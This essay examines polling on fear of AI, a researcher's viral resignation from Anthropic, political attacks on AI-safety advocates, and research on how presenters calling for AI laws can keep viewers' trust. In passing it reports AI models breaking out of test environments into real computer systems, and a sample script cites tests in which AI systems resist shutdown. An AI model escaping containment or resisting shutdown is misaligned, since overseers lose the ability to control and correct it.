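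Figures from September 2026 are much higher. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports 63 per cent, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. But Quinnipiac asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with than YouGov's question about the end of the human race, so comparing 46 per cent in 2023 with 73 per cent in 2026 exaggerates the rise.

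Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from late September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8 per cent too slowly. Most people want to slow AI down but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)

Pew Research Center has asked a broader question since 2021, about how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, the year ChatGPT became popular. It was still 52 per cent in June 2026. The paid videos, the bestselling book and the call for a prohibition all came during those flat years. If they made people more uneasy about AI in daily life, something else cancelled out the effect. (They may still have made people more afraid of extinction, which is a different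 worry.)

At least one poll had shifted before September. Semafor describes a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly four in ten Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier.

People can also believe AI is dangerous without making it a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, which leaves only about 2 per cent who thought it likely and did name AI. So roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction was likely named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Rounding makes these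 fractions imprecise, but believing extinction was likely seems to have had little effect on whether a voter made AI a priority.

### Whom do people trust about AI?

These results measure belief in the danger, and sometimes willingness to act, but not whether campaigners gained or lost trust. Pollsters have asked about trust, but mostly trust in companies and politicians.

| Source | Whom people rated | Share expressing trust |
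|---|---|---|
| Fathom, 2025 | Independent experts, to govern AI | 56% |
| Fathom, 2025 | Technology companies, to govern AI | 50% |
| Fathom, 2025 | The federal government, to govern AI | 35% |
| Semafor, 2026 | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | 24% |
| Labow, September 2026 | Democrats, to handle AI better than Republicans | 23% |
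| Labow, September 2026 | Republicans, to handle AI better than Democrats | 21% |

The first three rows come from a survey of 2,036 people by Fathom (2025), an organisation that works on AI governance. Fathom asked about governing AI, while Quinnipiac asked about company leaders in general, so the difference between their results doesn't mean that trust in companies halved in a year. The AP-NORC poll also gave people the option of trusting neither party, and 39 per cent chose it.

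Of the groups in the table, the experts in Fathom's survey most closely resemble a presenter who explains AI risk, and they did best, with consistent support across party lines. Similarly, when the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above the companies. But both results depend heavily on the word "independent", and respondents who trust an independent expert in the abstract may not think a researcher who fronts a petition is one.

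Party affects some kinds of trust more than others. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. This kind of trust corresponds to goodwill on the credibility scale, which is one of the things a political request is most likely to change.

Even with a poll about the campaigners themselves, it would be hard to isolate the effects of their campaigns, because many things made Americans more worried about AI in 2026, including job losses and rising electricity bills. A campaign may also raise concern while lowering trust in its speakers, and be judged a success because the polls show only the rise in concern.

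Advertising offers one way around this problem. MIRI planned to run advertisements on the streets of New York in November 2026. Suppose pollsters had surveyed people there and in a similar city without the advertisements, both before and after the campaign. If concern rose by 6 points in New York and by 4 in the other city, about 2 of the 6 points could be attributed to the campaign. The same comparison for trust in AI safety researchers would show whether the campaign had reduced that trust, and by how much.

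### A resignation with 173 million views

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

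Others had given much the same warning, often from more senior positions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or collective statements since 2023, including Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and a July 2026 open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. Lichtenberg gives view counts for two earlier resignation posts.

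| Who resigned | From | When | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | 173 million by 25 September |

The last figure, from *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), is 28 times Leike's. However, X counts a view when someone only scrolls past a post, and counts another if they come back, so views can exceed the number of people who read it.

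#### What Coxon asked for

Coxon called on his colleagues to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). A reporter who covers AI for Fortune (2026) complained that the post left the public anxious and "unsure what to do next". The most widely seen AI warning of the year is therefore a poor test of what happens when a presenter asks viewers to back a law. If anything, it shows that a catastrophe claim can spread very widely when the main request is aimed at someone other than the viewers.

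Coxon's accusation was also narrower than many summaries of it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, rather than fake. He also said in an interview that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would.

#### The first reactions

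Politicians made the demands that Coxon hadn't. Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, the left-wing Vermont senator, was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg thinks none of the earlier episodes got such a fast response from both sides.

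Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which the salience of AI, meaning how much it matters to people as an issue, rose more in one week than in the whole of the previous year. It rose from a low starting point, if Jain's 6 per cent is a fair guide. The rise also doesn't show whether people believed Coxon, because a scandal makes an issue salient whether or not the public likes the person who exposed it.

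Quinnipiac University's polls allow a rough comparison of opinion before and after the resignation. In September 2026, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Coxon warned about extinction, not daily life, so people could have taken the warning seriously without changing their answer. Still, a post with well over 100 million views and weeks of press coverage did not make people noticeably gloomier about AI in general.

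### Why Coxon, and not the others?

#### He gave something up

Coxon told Axios that he had resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Earlier experiments suggest that this should help his credibility, because speakers who argue against their own interest generally seem more honest, provided the audience can see the sacrifice.

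The timing makes this a weak explanation for his reach. When Axios published its scoop on 9 September, the post already had more than 115 million views. Many readers knew only that he had given up a good job, as Leike and Sharma had. The lost shares may have protected his reputation when people later began to look for a motive, but the sacrifice was incomplete because he still owned shares in OpenAI.

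Some people who stayed at Anthropic also supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, publicly backed the claim and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Two other Anthropic safety researchers agreed with Coxon's account. A sceptic could argue that the four share the same information and move in the same circles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of four strangers. But the support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee.

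#### People were already angry

Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. The public already resented the industry, so it was ready to hear an insider call it reckless. Several polling organisations found that local opposition to data centres became a majority in February and March 2026. By September, 77 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity prices, and the governors of Texas (a Republican) and Pennsylvania (a Democrat) had moved to pause or restrict data-centre construction.

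This explains why the warning did better in 2026 than it would have in 2023, but not why the letter from 1,100 employees did not have the same effect in July, when people were already angry. Another likely cause is the companies' own accidents. Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced during the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Engagious's focus groups found future risks more plausible after hearing about an incident of this kind, so the news probably made Coxon more believable. But the July letter also followed OpenAI's incident, so the accidents don't explain why its effect was different either.

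#### It spread because it was spreading

The third explanation is largely luck. The scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it more. The post that starts a cascade may differ from earlier ones only in its timing or in which accounts shared it first. Lichtenberg stresses that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

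A cascade can explain why Coxon's post spread so much more widely than Sharma's, even though both resigned from the same company with a similar message, seven months apart. But the theory fits almost any outcome, and would have worked equally well if Sharma's post had gone viral and Coxon's had not.

These explanations are compatible. Anger and accidents made the audience receptive, and chance probably decided which warning benefited. Only the first explanation has much to do with trust in the speaker, and it fits the timing worst. The episode is therefore weak evidence that campaigners should copy Coxon, and no pollster seems to have asked the public what it thought of him.

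#### The credit for leaving

*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) shows how opponents can undermine the credibility an insider gains by resigning. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, first took the story at face value, then decided that Coxon had belonged to an organised network of people worried about AI before he joined either company. On this account, Coxon already held his view when he arrived and chose a good moment to announce it, rather than changing his mind because of what he saw at work.

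Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Such a fear is close to what Wood calls a knowledge bias, so it should make Coxon seem somewhat less objective but only a little less honest. It also doesn't settle whether the warning is right, since someone who was already worried when they joined a company could have found good reasons there to stay worried.

### The opponents' case

The network Goertzel has in mind is effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Some of its members and donors see AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Opponents of AI regulation were attacking the movement long before Coxon resigned.

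Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of AI or a halt to it. She traced much of their money to a small circle of donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who she estimated had together given more than $1 billion. Sacks also cited polls in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. He took the difference as evidence that "propaganda money" had changed American opinion.

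The $1 billion doesn't support that conclusion, because it covers efforts to study the danger as well as to reduce it, and much of it never paid for anything the public would see. China and the United States also differ in many other ways that affect how people answer questions about technology, including what the press may print. Pew's figures fit the theory poorly too, since general concern jumped before most of the public campaigns and then stopped rising.

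Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also replied to Roytburg. He argued that most people who fear AI worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than the dangers the donors talk about. If the donors had bought public opinion, people would presumably fear extinction more. Quinnipiac's later poll gives him some support. In it, 52 per cent of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

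#### After Coxon

Attacks on AI safety advocates increased sharply within days of the resignation. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left", and found that all nine spiked after Coxon's post. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political action groups or the White House. Johnston concludes that the people who accuse campaigners of running a paid influence operation are running something similar themselves.

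Johnston belongs to the side being criticised. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises. His method can't show what share of the criticism came from industry, because he searched for accounts that were pushing a particular story, and such a search tends to find the most organised ones. The sudden spike in posts is also weak evidence of coordination, since sincere critics would have posted more after a widely discussed warning too. To his credit, he reports that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and that a few were on the left and dismissed the warnings as company hype.

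Avoiding political demands may not protect an organisation from criticism. METR, which mainly measures what AI models can do, was the target of one of the nine lines of attack. Johnston thinks critics singled it out because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just published an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier. If so, METR was attacked because of someone else's advocacy, the kind of spillover that some climate scientists feared.

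President Trump joined in, posting that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and a Pentagon account declared that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics of the administration called these attacks a distraction from growing public concern. The president's post matters more than thousands of anonymous ones because it gave Republicans a party position to adopt, which most of them had lacked. In the journal experiments, the speaker revealed its own political side, but here opponents labelled the speaker, which even a strictly non-partisan campaign can't prevent.

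### Are the parties moving apart?

Democrats and Republicans gave very different answers about AI in September 2026. The table lists surveys roughly by date, with the gap in percentage points.

| Survey | Opinion | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Worried that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | High risk to society | 49% | 47% | +2 |
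| YouGov, before Coxon's post | Worried that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Worried that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% | +17 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| Labow, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |

The gaps are wider in the later surveys partly because the questions were worded differently. The third row comes from a YouGov survey question that didn't mention AI. The fifth, from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), counts only people who chose "very serious", which can produce a larger gap than also counting people with milder worries.

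The safest comparison is between the first and fourth rows, which both come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by 1 point among conservatives. Dror Walter's remark that AI had not become politicised "at least not yet" now looks out of date, at least for belief in the danger.

Conservatives are no less worried about AI after three years of warnings and demands, which could give campaigners some comfort. In the worst case described earlier, a divisive demand would have lowered conservatives' belief in the danger, as the carbon tax seemed to among Republicans. But two effects may have cancelled out, with news about AI raising conservatives' concern while party loyalty, or irritation with campaigners, held it down. Liberals may have become more worried because they distrust a president who promotes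 AI, whatever the campaigners did.

The polls can't isolate the effect of the attacks either. YouGov compared only two dates, three years apart, and the other September surveys had no matching August survey. Trump had posted about the hoax by 25 September, and AP-NORC finished its interviews on the 28th, so some people may have answered before they heard of it. A majority of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast that same week, so the attacks hadn't persuaded most of the president's party that there was nothing to worry about.

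A better study would re-survey people who had answered questions about AI before September. Researchers could then check whether Republicans who had seen the attacks lost more trust in AI safety researchers than Republicans who hadn't. They would still have to account for the fact that people who follow politics closely see more attacks and are often already more partisan.

### When the audience learns about the money

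Viewers of a sponsored explainer have a more personal relationship with the speaker than the public has with a campaign group. They may have followed the creator for years before an AI safety group paid for a video. Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a popular YouTube channel, made a video in September 2026 about being offered money. Viewers may trust a creator more for discussing such an offer openly, but they may also wonder which other creators accepted one and kept quiet.

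Research on persuasion knowledge gives some reason to expect this. Viewers who see a sponsor's name at the start of a video can discount the message immediately, but those who discover a payment later may also distrust the creator's older videos. Undisclosed payments on the pro-AI side carry the same risk and make it harder for that side to complain about sponsored warnings, but they don't make the warnings more trustworthy. A viewer who learns that both sides have paid creators could reasonably decide to believe neither.

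Comments under a video are a poor guide to how common these reactions are, because people who feel cheated have more reason to write than people who don't mind, and those who quietly stop watching leave no comment. Creators could learn more from YouTube's figures on how many subscribers each video gained and lost. A channel could compare its sponsored AI videos with its other sponsored science videos. If viewers object to sponsorship in general, the losses should be similar. A larger loss after the AI videos would suggest that viewers object to the subject or the call to action, and comparing AI videos with and without a call to action would help show which.

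### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Some people blamed AI warnings for an attack on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which is a more serious accusation than bias or hidden funding. A listener who hears that a handful of companies may soon kill everyone might conclude that violence against their leaders is justified, even though campaigns such as ControlAI's ask only for letters and laws.

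We can't tell from one attack how much the warnings contributed, and most people who hear them harm nobody. But a campaign can lose trust over violence it did not want. In Thürmer and colleagues' second survey, the arrested scientist somewhat reduced trust in the whole field, though we can't extend that result to an attack on someone's home. The attacker would presumably be a member of the public, not a scientist, so people should connect the attack less with researchers, but violence is far more shocking than a blocked railway line.

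A call to action could make the blame more or less plausible. If an explainer gives frightened viewers something legal and peaceful to do, the presenter can point to that afterwards, but opponents may reply that the presenter told people to act.

### Too close to the companies?

Other critics think campaigners have lost trust for a reason unrelated to what they ask of the public. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that people outside it should take the lead. The philosopher Émile Torres makes a harsher version of the argument in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026). Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its sale of shares to the public to bring the movement billions of dollars. Amodei now denies any link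 with effective altruism, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)

Williams and Torres's complaint is almost the opposite of Sacks's. Sacks accuses the donors of turning the public against AI, while Williams and Torres accuse them of being tied to a company that builds it. A viewer can accept both complaints, and each gives her a reason to doubt a presenter with effective altruist funding.

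If a group's financial ties to AI companies are the problem, it can't regain trust by dropping its call to action, and would do better to refuse the money. If it took the money and also stopped asking for restrictions on the companies, it might look worse than before, because people could think it had been paid to keep quiet. It is plausible that these ties cause distrust, since polls find that three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But the polls don't prove it, because few people outside politics and technology are likely to know who funds whom.

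After Coxon's post, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI. This was progress for campaigners, but it also gave new evidence to people who already suspected a scheme, because three widely distrusted men were now making a milder version of the campaigners' request.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues against the suspicion that AI companies invented the worry about AI risk to raise their share price. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, points out that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10 per cent or higher.

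Alexander's evidence that the warnings are sincere is a good argument against a plot, but it may not restore trust, because Williams's charge is about independence. A sincere researcher who owns shares in an AI company, or hopes to work for one, may still go easy on it.

Some effective altruists feel harmed by other people's statements. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) complains that the public now knows a movement that paid for malaria nets mainly for saying that AI will kill everyone. Olvera writes that many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe this. Outsiders have little way of knowing that because, as Olvera admits, much of the movement has kept quiet while the administration and the press singled it out.

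## Can a speaker advocate at less cost to trust?

Presenters who call for a law are usually told to be open about their values and funding, separate evidence from opinion, follow their own advice, and show some emotion. Researchers have tested all of these recommendations, though mostly on topics other than AI, and the evidence supports some much more strongly than others.

### Stating one's values

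There is an ethical case for disclosing values, whatever the effect on trust. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) points out that values can influence which questions scientists ask, how much evidence they require and which words they use. Scientists can rarely remove that influence, but they can tell people about it.

Suppose a presenter thinks a false alarm about AI would waste some money, while a missed warning could lead to everyone's death. She will reasonably issue a warning on weaker evidence than someone who mainly fears raising a false alarm. Viewers need to know how she weighs these two errors to judge how much her warning means.

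Elliott and colleagues ran two experiments, each with almost 500 Americans, to test whether disclosing values lowers trust in a scientist. Participants saw the last slide of a talk by an invented scientist, Dr Riley Spence, about BPA, a chemical used in plastics. In some versions Spence called either public health or economic growth a top national priority, and in others he didn't mention values. In the first experiment he concluded that BPA did or did not harm people. In the second he recommended stronger or weaker regulation. The table shows how stating a value changed trust in him, in points on a seven-point scale.

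| Value stated | Alongside a finding | Alongside a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −0.89 | −1.05 |
| Public health | −0.46 | −0.27 (not significant) |

No group of participants trusted Spence significantly more for stating a value. Those who didn't share the value usually trusted him less, and sometimes those who shared it did too. People who put health first trusted him 0.92 points less if he stated the same priority and then reported that BPA was harmful. Perhaps they suspected that his priority had biased his conclusion. When he recommended stronger regulation instead, stating that priority made almost no difference to trust among people who shared it (−0.06).

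There is only weak support for advising a presenter to state her values next to the request and keep them away from the evidence. That advice would rest on a comparison of two small subgroups from separate experiments, which is only one of many comparisons the data allow.

The loss of trust may not be real. Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the first experiment with 988 Americans. Stating a value lowered Spence's rating by 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant. When they analysed the original data in the same way, the drop was 0.52 points. Their margin of error rules out a loss larger than about d = 0.2. They suggest that during the pandemic people had grown used to hearing scientists talk about protecting public health.

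People did rate Spence about 0.6 points higher when he put public health first than when he put growth first. The averages Hicks and Lobato report imply that, compared with saying nothing, the health statement raised his rating by about 0.2 points and the growth statement lowered it by about 0.4. Their sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, so a more typical audience might react differently.

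Which value a presenter discloses probably matters more than whether she discloses one. Few viewers will object if she says she puts people's safety ahead of getting new products sooner, a value close to public health. If she adds that she wants to break the power of technology billionaires, many will decide which party she belongs to. *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, which tested a medical scientist's account of their reasons for developing AI for diagnosis, recommends talking about altruistic motives instead of credentials or ambition. That advice rests largely on correlations between people's answers, but it fits Beall and colleagues' finding that Dr Wilson's credibility depended most on whether readers thought he wanted to serve the public.

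### Disclosing who paid

Disclosing a sponsor usually lowers credibility somewhat. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers on labels that tell people a company has paid for what they are watching or reading. The average correlation between disclosure and credibility was −0.13, or a d of about −0.27.

Almost all of the loss came from labels that people saw after the content. The correlation was −0.42 (a d of roughly −0.9) for those labels and −0.01 for labels shown before or during the content. This fits the theory of persuasion knowledge, since people who learn about the sponsor at the end may feel deceived.

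The size of this difference is uncertain, because only 15 of the 82 estimates came from labels shown afterwards, and those studies may have differed from the others in other ways. All of them also concerned brands, not political causes. A label at the end still comes from the creator, whereas viewers who learn about a payment months later from a journalist or an opponent have more reason to think the creator hid it. The loss is probably larger in that case, but these figures don't measure it.

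The practical lesson for creators caught up in the dispute over paid AI videos is to name the funder in the opening seconds. Deciding how much to say about the funder is harder. Eisend and colleagues found that recognising something as advertising did not make people find it less credible, but understanding that it was meant to persuade them did. "A campaign group sponsored this video" may therefore reduce trust less than "a campaign group that wants to ban superintelligence sponsored this video". But the second sentence is more honest, and viewers who look up the group will learn its aim anyway.

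### Separating evidence from recommendation

A speaker can recommend a policy without pretending that science requires it. Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, tested how much this helps in three German disputes, with about 2,000 participants for each. Participants read a news item about a scientist who reported a finding and gave advice based on it. In the dispute over pandemic school closures, one version of the scientist insisted that "politicians must now listen to the science". Post and Bienzeisler call this style epistocratic, after epistocracy, or rule by those who know. The other version said there were good reasons for the same policy but mentioned its drawbacks and called for an open debate about how to weigh the two.

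The table shows the effect size for how much more people trusted the scientist who invited debate. Opponents are readers whose views were already strongly opposed to the advice.

| Advice | All readers | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep domestic flights | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Ban domestic flights | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Shoot wolves in residential areas | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Protect wolves | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Open schools | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.26 |
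| Close schools | 0.10 (not significant) | No clear gain |

These gains are large for a change of a few sentences, and they came from the people a campaigner is most likely to lose. Supporters mostly trusted both versions equally, except that people who already wanted schools open trusted the scientist slightly less (−0.21) when he invited debate on school openings.

Gains were smallest in the schools dispute, perhaps because people had argued about it for a year and made up their minds about the experts. People who present on AI risk may face the same problem now that the president has called fears of AI a hoax.

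The comparison was with a scientist who gave politicians orders, so we can't tell whether inviting debate is better for trust than giving no advice. The more modest version also dropped the command, admitted costs and left the decision to society all at once. Readers may mainly have disliked being told what politicians "must" do. In the wolf dispute, Post and Bienzeisler found that whether readers thought the article invited debate accounted for most or all of the effect, but they didn't measure whether readers found the other scientist rude.

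They also did not test a menu of options. The scientist in these articles favoured one option, unlike Pielke's honest broker. The closest test is Wilson's Facebook post on the pros and cons of two climate policies, which did not clearly change his credibility. A presenter therefore has no strong reason to replace her recommendation with a list of options, as long as she presents the recommendation as a judgement that others could reasonably reject.

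*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust* supports the same approach. Across several preregistered studies, people found a scientist more trustworthy, and believed the research more, when the description suggested high rather than low intellectual humility. In one study they were also more willing to follow the scientist's recommendations. Here too the comparison was with an unattractive alternative, so some of the difference may be a penalty for arrogance.

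Modesty could also make the recommendation less persuasive. Post and Bienzeisler did not measure whether readers changed their minds about schools, flights or wolves, and they suggest that the more forceful scientist might have changed more minds. They cite research on COVID-19 vaccines by Petersen and others, in which openness about a vaccine's drawbacks raised trust in the authorities but lowered willingness to be vaccinated. Similarly, a presenter who admits that licensing would delay useful products may be believed by more people but persuade fewer to send letters. If the vote on a bill is next week, she may care more about the letters than about trust.

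### Living by the message

Climate scientists who use a lot of energy at home lose credibility when they tell others to save it. In the larger of two experiments in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019), 3,646 Americans read about a leading researcher who gave a talk advising the audience to save energy and recommending one of six policies. When asked how much energy he used at home, he described either a modest, efficient house or a large one with a high energy bill.

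On a scale from −1 to +1, the speaker's credibility was 0.51 with the modest house and 0.07 with the large one. Part of that gap comes from the scale itself, because one of its six statements was that his behaviour matched his advice. The effect on policy support is harder to dismiss, because participants rated the policy before they rated him. For five of the six policies, support was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when he had the large house. Support for renewable energy, the most popular policy, hardly changed.

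Researchers can regain credibility by changing their behavior. In the second experiment, with 1,772 people, a researcher who used to fly a lot or waste energy at home but had since cut back was about as credible as one with a low footprint in the team's earlier study. Partial reform worked nearly as well as complete reform.

People don't seem to judge consistency by the amount of harm done. In Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, one of the researchers recalls that participants cared more about energy use at home than about flying, although flying adds much more to a researcher's footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that many people excuse flights as part of the job. The team originally advised saving energy oneself as a defense against personal attacks, but the article calls that advice "incomplete".

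#### What is the equivalent for AI?

Whether a speaker's link to AI looks hypocritical should depend on what she asks for. She can call for a ban on superintelligence and still edit her video with a chatbot, since proposals such as MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep the AI applications they have. Using the chatbot would contradict her message if she were urging viewers to boycott AI companies. Some viewers will see hypocrisy in both cases, so she would do well to explain the difference before a critic accuses her of it.

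Working for an AI company is more awkward. An employee who thinks her employer might help cause a catastrophe has to explain why she still works there. She may answer that safety research has to be done where the models are, and viewers may accept this, as they seem to accept climate scientists' flights to conferences. But those flights plainly add to emissions, whereas people who worry about AI disagree about whether safety staff at these companies reduce the danger or help the companies move faster. Viewers who hold the second view will count her job against her, as they would a climate scientist's large house with a high energy bill.

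Shares in an AI company are harder to excuse, because nobody needs them to do research. If the climate results carry over, selling the shares should restore most of the speaker's lost credibility. Jacob Coxon's resignation resembles the reformed researcher's change of habits, although he kept shares in OpenAI. A presenter who depends on donors with such shares can't sell them herself, but she can name the donors or turn down their money.

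All of this extrapolates from heating bills to careers and investments. The direction seems safer to assume than the size.

### Feeling and personal stories

Scientists may not need to hide their feelings about their work to protect their credibility, though they often do. In an experiment reported in *Narratives of hope and concern* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025), 882 Americans read a blog post about climate change by an invented Professor Wilson. The professor was optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about the future, and gave either statistics on heat waves or a story about the day a heat wave closed his children's school.

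Neither choice significantly changed his credibility on its own, but the combination did. Readers of the personal story rated him 5.18 out of 7 when he was optimistic and 4.70 when he was neutral, a d of about 0.4. Their ratings when he was pessimistic did not differ clearly from either.

Much of this gap comes from the low score for the neutral story, so it is a weaker reason to tell hopeful stories than it first appears. The published averages imply that a neutral professor who gave only statistics scored about 5.0. Optimism therefore seems mostly to have offset the harm of telling a personal story without emotion. Van Eck and van der Meer suggest that people may accept a scientist as a detached expert or as a concerned citizen, but dislike a mixture. This resembles Rabinovich and colleagues' finding about matching an audience's expectations.

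Optimism could also reduce people's willingness to take climate action. Among those who read the statistics, willingness was 3.77 when the professor was optimistic and 4.24 when he was neutral. Pessimism made the post more emotionally intense, but it didn't make people more worried about climate change or more willing to act.

The study had about 147 readers for each version, so it could have missed modest losses of credibility. The professor also didn't ask for a law, and most readers have lived through a heat wave, while nobody has a comparable story about an AI catastrophe. A presenter could truthfully describe when she began to worry, and if she does, she should let the worry show. If her video is mostly evidence, she loses nothing by leaving her feelings out.

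### One ending, written twice

Suppose an AI researcher with a YouTube channel has made a ten-minute explainer, and an invented campaign group called License AI has paid for it. This ending makes a bare demand:

> The science is clear. AI could kill us all, and only a licensing law can stop it. You must write to your representative today. Thanks to License AI for sponsoring this video.

In the revised version, the researcher names the sponsor in the first few seconds: "License AI, which campaigns for stricter AI laws, paid for this video." The ending then becomes:

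> The tests I showed you are evidence that some AI systems will resist being shut down. They don't show how likely a catastrophe is, and researchers disagree about that. How we respond is a political choice. I care more about avoiding a disaster we can't undo than about getting new products sooner, so I support a licensing law. It would delay some useful tools, and it might favour big companies. I owned shares in an AI company but sold them before making this video. If you agree with me, you can write to your representative. The full bill is linked below, so you can check what you'd be supporting.

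Every statement has to be true of the speaker, or the changes become a way of deceiving people. The table separates the evidence for each change from the judgement needed to apply it here.

| Change | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the sponsor at the start | Eisend and colleagues found much lower credibility when labels came afterwards | A campaign group affects viewers much as a brand does |
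| Separating tests from policy and admitting costs | Post and Bienzeisler found more trust, mainly among opponents | The gain carries over to AI and is worth any lost letters |
| Stating a value beside the request | Mixed: Elliott and colleagues found losses, Hicks and Lobato no clear one | Honesty justifies a small risk |
| Mentioning the sale of shares | Attari and colleagues found that reformed behaviour restored credibility | Viewers treat shares like a carbon footprint |
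| "You can" instead of "you must" | Forceful wording makes people angrier, on average | The same is true of political requests about AI |
| Linking to the bill | Shoppers trusted sales tactics they could check | Viewers see a bill in the same way |

The revised ending takes about four times as long to read aloud, and some viewers will click away before the request. The researcher can cut most of it. She should keep the sponsor's name at the start regardless of how viewers react, because they are entitled to know who paid. If she has room for only one other change, she should probably choose the line between evidence and policy, since it produced the clearest gains among people who disliked the advice.
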